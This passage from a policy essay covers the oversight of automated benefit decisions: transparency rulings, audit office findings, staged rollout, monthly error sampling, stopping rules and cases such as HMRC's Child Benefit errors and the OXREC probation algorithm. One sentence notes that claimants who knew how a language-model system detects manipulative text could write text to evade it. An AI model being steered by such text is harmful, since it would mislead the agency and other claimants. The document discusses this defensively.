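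The Houston school district used software to score its teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The supplier treated its method as a trade secret, the district did not check the scores, and an expert for the teachers could not reproduce them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were correct. He did not order the supplier to reveal its method, reasoning that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to strike down the district's policy. The parties settled later that year, so no trial tested this view, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

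Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to disclose the source code of a program called BOSCO. The government uses BOSCO to check whether applicants for an electricity discount count as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumers (*Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*). The foundation Civio (2025) first asked for the code in 2018. A court order published by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, records that the council granted only part of the request and that a lower court refused the code to protect intellectual property. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) reversed that refusal after weighing the competing interests.

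The judgment still allows some secrecy. Civio itself says that national security and intellectual property are no longer *absolute* barriers, and Quintana (2026), the judge who drafted the ruling, still lists intellectual property and public security as limits on access. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, considers the case a precedent for others to follow, but sees nothing new in how the court balanced the interests.

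Source code would be much less useful to someone whose claim a language model had refused. BOSCO's code contains the eligibility rules, so an expert can compare them with the law, but an agency could hand over all the code that runs a language model without revealing anything about how it decides claims. The prompt, the guidance and the test results are the closest equivalent to the "choices, data and assumptions" in the Dutch ruling. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, a Spanish article of 2026, argues that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance. That argument applies particularly well to prompts, since an instruction that tells a model what counts as good cause affects thousands of people, who should be able to read it.

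### Who should see what

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in preventing competitors from obtaining a model's design through a benefit appeal, but that interest seldom extends to the documents a claimant needs most. The agency should own the prompts it uses, even if a contractor wrote them. The contract should also allow the agency to publish its test results, since some software licences forbid this.

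The security argument is stronger for some documents than for others. Claimants who know the legal test can only use it to send the right evidence, which helps everyone. If they know exactly how the system detects text meant to manipulate it, they can write text that escapes detection. Publishing all the reference cases would also spoil them, because suppliers could train the next model on them. The invented agency therefore grants access in stages:

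| | Public | The claimant | Auditors and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates, including failed tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the claim | No | Yes, without other people's private data | Yes |
| Reference cases | A few, anonymised | A few, anonymised | All |
| Supplier's technical documents | No | What she needs to challenge the decision | Yes |
| Methods for detecting manipulation | No | No, unless they affected her claim | Yes |

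This resembles the Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. One weakness is that a judge who reads a technical document without the claimant's expert present may not notice what is wrong with it. Some legal systems also bar courts from relying on evidence that one side cannot see. If the agency can't explain a refusal without a document it is not allowed to disclose, it should follow the reasoning in the Houston case and stop using the system for such refusals.

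### What audit offices found missing

Few agencies seem to have anything like a complete evidence file. The broadest survey is the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), in which the Dutch national audit office asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, including ones they had abandoned. Of the 287 that were in use or on trial, 132 had a risk assessment, 81 had none, and for 74 the organisation didn't know, so 54% had no known assessment. A third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk had none.

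Many of the systems behind these figures were early experiments, and some organisations said they would assess the risks before real use. But the auditors did not check the organisations' answers or read the assessments, some of which were only quick scans. The organisations also could not say whether 42 of the 120 systems in use worked as expected. One explanation the Netherlands Court of Audit offers is that nobody had set goals in advance.

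The auditors also noticed that organisations have an incentive to classify a system as low-risk, since this spares them the AI Act's strict requirements. Three organisations put their fingerprint comparison systems in three different risk classes, although they may have used the systems for different purposes. Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the public register of algorithms. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet conceded that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

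The computers that run the models may be no better documented. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025) found that the government had not made the mandatory risk assessments for two-thirds of its main cloud services. An agency that uses a model through such a service needs to know where its claim files go before it can assure a court that it still has the logs.

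In Australia, the New South Wales Audit Office's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten state agencies with the most significant use of AI or potential for it. The results were better for individual projects than for the agencies' general rules. Of 15 projects, 13 had been through the state's AI assessment, and the other two dated from before it existed. Four of the 15 projects had no assessment of cyber risks. Only four of the ten agencies had considered whether AI required changes to their IT procedures, such as more testing before and after launch, and only one had considered what AI meant for purchasing and contracts. The state does not require agencies to consider purchasing and contracts, and the Ontario purchase shows why it should.

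Four of the ten also listed only the AI systems that had gone through the assessment. An auditor mainly wants to find systems that someone forgot to assess, and those are missing from such a list. A complete list has to start from what the agency buys and runs, including AI features that arrive in updates to ordinary office software.

The National Audit Office's guide, published in Britain in May 2026, is meant to help audit committees ask better questions. The questions are sensible, but an official could answer "yes" to most of them without producing any evidence. A committee should ask for a document each time:

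| Question in the guide, in short | What the committee should ask to see |
|---|---|
| Is it clear how the agency will measure success? | The error limits, with a date before the test |
| Is the testing robust, planned and properly resourced? | The raw results of every test, and the staff hours set aside for the next |
| Is it clear how evidence will lead the agency to stop, expand or redesign a pilot? | The conditions in the signed decision to go live |
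| Who is accountable for AI inside a supplier's product? | The contract, and the name of the official who signed the decision |
| Are there documented principles on traceability? | One refused claim, chosen by the committee, which staff reconstruct from the log |

The last request takes an afternoon. The committee should choose the claim without warning, because staff who know it in advance can prepare.

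## Starting small, monitoring and stopping

The evidence file describes the system, the claims and the law as they were when the agency ran its tests, and all three will change. Suppose the invented agency's system is wrong in 12% of claims from people who resigned and in 2% of all others. If resignations make up 10% of claims, the error rate is 3%. If a change in the labour market raises their share to 25%, the error rate rises to 4.5%, even though the system is the same.

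The law can change without anyone updating the software. A 2022 Australian act required officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling benefits for a breach of the conditions. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that the system went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a breach. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, quality checks missed this for over two years. A check that only compares decisions with the system's own rules would not reveal that those rules no longer match the law.

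Suppliers also replace models, sometimes within months. The agency therefore has to introduce the system gradually, keep testing it and be ready to stop it.

### Three stages

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Processes new claims while officials decide them without seeing its output | On 600 random claims, the upper end of the range for its error rate is below the officers' 6%, and every document reached the model complete |
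| Favourable outcomes only | Proposes grants; officials decide all other claims without a recommendation | Wrongful grants stay below the agency's 10% limit, and entitled people in every group get their money about equally fast |
| Capped share | Proposes grants and refusals for a random 10% of claims | At most 27 wrongful refusals among about 2,000 entitled claimants, and three monthly checks in a row without an alarm |

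The silent stage saves no time, but it tests the system on this month's claims without affecting anyone. It also shows whether the scanner and the database deliver the input the model needs. It can't show how officials react to the output, or how claimants would have answered the system's questions.

In the second stage, a mistake mainly costs the public money. The weakness is that officials will soon realise that a file without a recommendation is one the system would have refused. The agency can avoid this by using the system on only half the claims, so that most files without a recommendation are ones the system never processed.

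The cap in the third stage limits the harm from an unexpected fault. If the error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, about 12 more people a month get a wrong decision, compared with 125 without the cap. The agency can also compare the 10% of claims the system handles with the other 90%. In six months, the system would handle about 2,500 claims and propose roughly 500 refusals. Officials need to re-examine only those refusals to count the wrongful ones, which takes about 250 hours. If the system passes, the agency can repeat the trial with seeded errors and then raise the cap in steps.

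Passing a stage is evidence only for the process the agency used in that stage. HMRC, the UK tax authority, matched Child Benefit records with travel data, without using a language model, to find claimants who had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error in Child Benefit payments* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people. Before suspending payments, HMRC checked its payroll data for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches.

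When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it left out the payroll check "in order to streamline the process", a minister told UK Parliament (2025). It opened 23,794 enquiries before pausing in October. HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 families, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

The missing check may not explain all of these errors. Removing 12% of matches again would have spared only about 2,900 families. The travel data also included flights that people had booked but never taken, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC had made its letters longer and more complex. If HMRC had first tried the new process on a few hundred families, it would probably have noticed the problem before it affected thousands.

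### A monthly check of 200 claims

Each month, the agency draws 200 claims at random from those the system has handled. Officials decide them afresh, without seeing the system's output or the letter, and a senior lawyer settles any differences. At an error rate of 3%, the agency should expect 6 errors. It investigates if there are 12 or more. The chance of a false alarm is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(200,k) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(200−k), summed from k = 12 to 200,

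which is 1.8%, or about one month in fifty. If the error rate has doubled to 6%, the same formula gives a 54% chance of an alarm each month. Other thresholds are possible:

| Errors that set off the alarm | False alarms at a 3% error rate | Chance of catching a 6% error rate in one month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month in 12 | 77% | 99% |
| 12 | 1 month in 50 | 54% | 90% |
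| 14 | 1 month in 320 | 32% | 68% |

Twelve is a reasonable compromise, since staff soon ignore an alarm that gives a false warning every year. But it often misses smaller changes. The rise to 4.5% in the earlier example would set it off in only about one month in five. The agency should therefore also add up the errors across months. Over a year, it would find about 108 instead of 72, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

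The lawyer's role is essential because the officials make mistakes too. If the officials are wrong in 6% of claims and the system in 3%, the two will disagree on about 17 of the 200 claims, and the system will be wrong in only about a third of those. An agency that counted every disagreement as a system error would trigger an alarm nearly every month.

A random sample also contains few wrongful refusals. If the system wrongly refuses 1% of entitled claimants, 200 random claims will include one or two of these errors, while 200 refusals will include about eight. The agency should therefore sample refusals separately. For minority-language claimants, it can check every refusal, about 40 files a month.

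### Why appeals and complaints undercount errors

Counting appeals misses many errors. People who wrongly receive a benefit don't appeal, and many who are wrongly refused don't know that the agency made a mistake, can't understand the letter or are too exhausted to dispute the decision. Managers may still prefer counting appeals to a monthly check because it costs the agency nothing extra.

The groups that the system treats worst may also appeal least. In the invented example used earlier, the system wrongly refused 2% of entitled majority-language claimants and 10.8% of entitled minority-language claimants. If 40% of those wrongly refused in the first group appealed and won, but only 10% in the second, an administration that counted only successful appeals would estimate error rates of 0.8% and 1.1%, and would miss most of the fivefold difference.

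A sudden rise in complaints is a useful early warning and should prompt an investigation, but a low number is no evidence that the system works. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants during its first rollout, perhaps because people notice quickly when a regular payment stops. People whose first claim fails have no such payment to miss, so they may be less likely to complain.

### What triggers a full retest

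| Change | What software can rerun | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All reference cases, including repeated, reworded and reordered files and changed names | Read every changed outcome, check the reasons and repeat the trial with seeded errors |
| New prompt or guidance | The same tests | Compare the text with the elements of the legal test, then do the same as for a new model |
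| Amended law or new judgment | Pairs of claims dated before and after the change | Correct the labels of the affected reference cases first |
| New claimant group | Very little, until the agency has cases from that group | Collect and label files, and keep the group out of the system meanwhile |

HMRC's experience suggests adding a fifth trigger, the removal or addition of a step in the process.

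Once officials have settled the right answers to a test, software can rerun it, often overnight, but rerunning it doesn't show whether those answers are still right. The Australian employment department has commissioned two reviews, one to check whether decisions follow the law and the other to check whether the computer system follows the department's policy and business rules (DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*).

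A supplier might also change the system without telling the agency. To detect this, the agency can select 200 reference cases that each had the same outcome in every earlier run, and rerun them every night. If several outcomes change at once, something in the system has probably changed.

Requiring weeks of tests for each new sentence in a prompt may discourage people from improving it, so the agency can collect small improvements and test them together every three months. If a fault is too urgent to wait, the agency should have officials handle the affected claims in the meantime.

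### Seven years of faulty risk scores

From 2018, the Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OXREC to estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend. OXREC was a statistical formula, not a language model. It turned thirteen characteristics, such as age, work and drug use, into a percentage and a low, medium or high risk category. Probation officers had to use it when they prepared advice for prosecutors and judges.

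The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Dutch justice inspectorate published in February 2026, identifies these errors among others:

- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and the other way round.
- It gave drug problems too little weight, 0.512 instead of 0.571, when it calculated the risk of any new offence.
- It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis, for example, got scores that were too low.

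The inspectors concluded that OXREC had never produced a correct prediction in the service's software. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The inspectorate reported the errors to the service in July 2025, about seven years after the launch. If staff used it as often in other years, the errors had affected about 300,000 assessments by then.

Many of the scores were only slightly wrong. The inspectors compared the faulty and correct calculations for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. The faulty calculation gave the wrong risk category for reoffending in general in about 21% of combinations, usually one that was too low, and for violent reoffending in about 6%. The simulation gives rare and common combinations equal weight, so these percentages are not shares of real people. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*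 (2026), does not make this distinction when it says the service misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter" of its recommendations.

The service had too few software tests and did not periodically check OXREC's predictions after launch. The formulas were public, so someone could have calculated one prisoner's score by hand and compared it with the score on the screen, which should have revealed the swapped formulas in an afternoon. Everyday use gave little sign of the error, because officers' own judgement matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases. But they entered that judgement immediately after seeing the score, so the agreement was weak evidence that the score was right.

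The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 but did not pause OXREC until 12 February 2026. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the responsible state secretary explains that officers first needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, they would have used OXREC about 25,000 more times in those seven months. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) describes what eventually replaced OXREC: the officers' own structured judgement, checked by a colleague. The service could have prepared this fallback before launching OXREC.

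### Stopping rules and the return to manual work

An agency should write its stopping rules before launch, because afterwards there will always be a backlog, a contract or a minister's announcement that makes stopping inconvenient. The invented agency adopts these:

| Finding | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 12 or more errors in the monthly check | Officials decide all proposed refusals without the system's output from that day, and check 200 more claims within a week |
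| 9 or more errors in the second 200 | The agency stops the system for all claims |
| A refusal based on an incomplete file or a law that does not exist | The agency stops the system for that type of claim until it knows the cause |
| A new model or an amended law that nobody has tested | The agency stops the system for all affected claims |

If the true error rate is still 3%, the first two rules together will stop the system by mistake about once in thirty years. If the rate has doubled, the second sample will confirm the alarm 85% of the time.

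If the system's error rate suddenly doubled to 6%, it would still be no worse than the officers' own, but the system would probably be repeating one mistake. Once the agency knows the cause, it can let the system handle the unaffected claims again.

The rules must also name an official who may stop the system without permission from the supplier or the project team, because a warning alone may not be enough. The Netherlands Court of Audit criticised an algorithm of the Dutch benefits agency in May 2025, and the agency was still using it in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The algorithm finds parents who may need help to avoid large childcare benefit debts, so stopping it would make those parents harder to find. The auditors were concerned that fraud investigators could read notes from conversations with them. An agency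 can fix that kind of fault without switching off the algorithm, but it still needs a deadline for the fix.

Stopping is realistic only if the agency still has enough trained officials to decide claims by hand. Suppose an agency receives 4,200 claims a month, each of which takes half an hour by hand and 20 minutes with the system, and it has cut its staff by a third to match. If it stops the system, its officials can decide only about 2,800 claims a month, and after three months the backlog equals a full month's claims. The agency should therefore keep some of the staff time it saves as a reserve, and decide in advance which claimants to pay first.

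The agency can also permanently reserve a random 10% of claims for officials working without the system. This keeps the officials in practice and helps to explain any rise in the system's error rate. If the officials' error rate rises too, the claims have probably become harder. If only the system's rate rises, the agency should look for a fault.

### Correcting decisions already made

After stopping a faulty system, the agency has to find the people the system has already harmed. The version records and the last monthly check without an alarm help establish when the fault began. If the fault lasted two months, the agency decided about 8,300 claims in that time and refused about 1,700 of them. Officials can re-examine all the refusals in about 850 hours, or far fewer if they know the cause and can search the logs for it.

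The agency can run the repaired system on the saved files to decide which to read first. Officials should still read a sample of the files that the system marks as correct, because the repair may be incomplete.

The agency should reopen wrongful refusals on its own initiative and pay what it owes, even if the deadline for an appeal has passed. It needs to check before launch that the law allows this. IDM reports that Australia's employment department is reviewing each affected case and paying compensation. People who received money by mistake and spent it in good faith should not have to repay it, since the agency counted approvals as low-risk on the assumption that it would bear that cost.

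Errors are harder to correct if an official made the final decision. The Dutch state secretary told parliament that nobody can establish whether OXREC's errors changed any advice, because it is impossible to reconstruct a probation officer's judgement afterwards. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service's director could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely.

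The state secretary is right about the officers' reasoning. But if the service kept the answers that officers entered, it can recalculate the scores and identify everyone whose risk category changes, starting with people still in prison or under supervision. An agency can go further if it has officials record their own findings before they see a model's output, because it can then look up which decisions they changed after seeing it.
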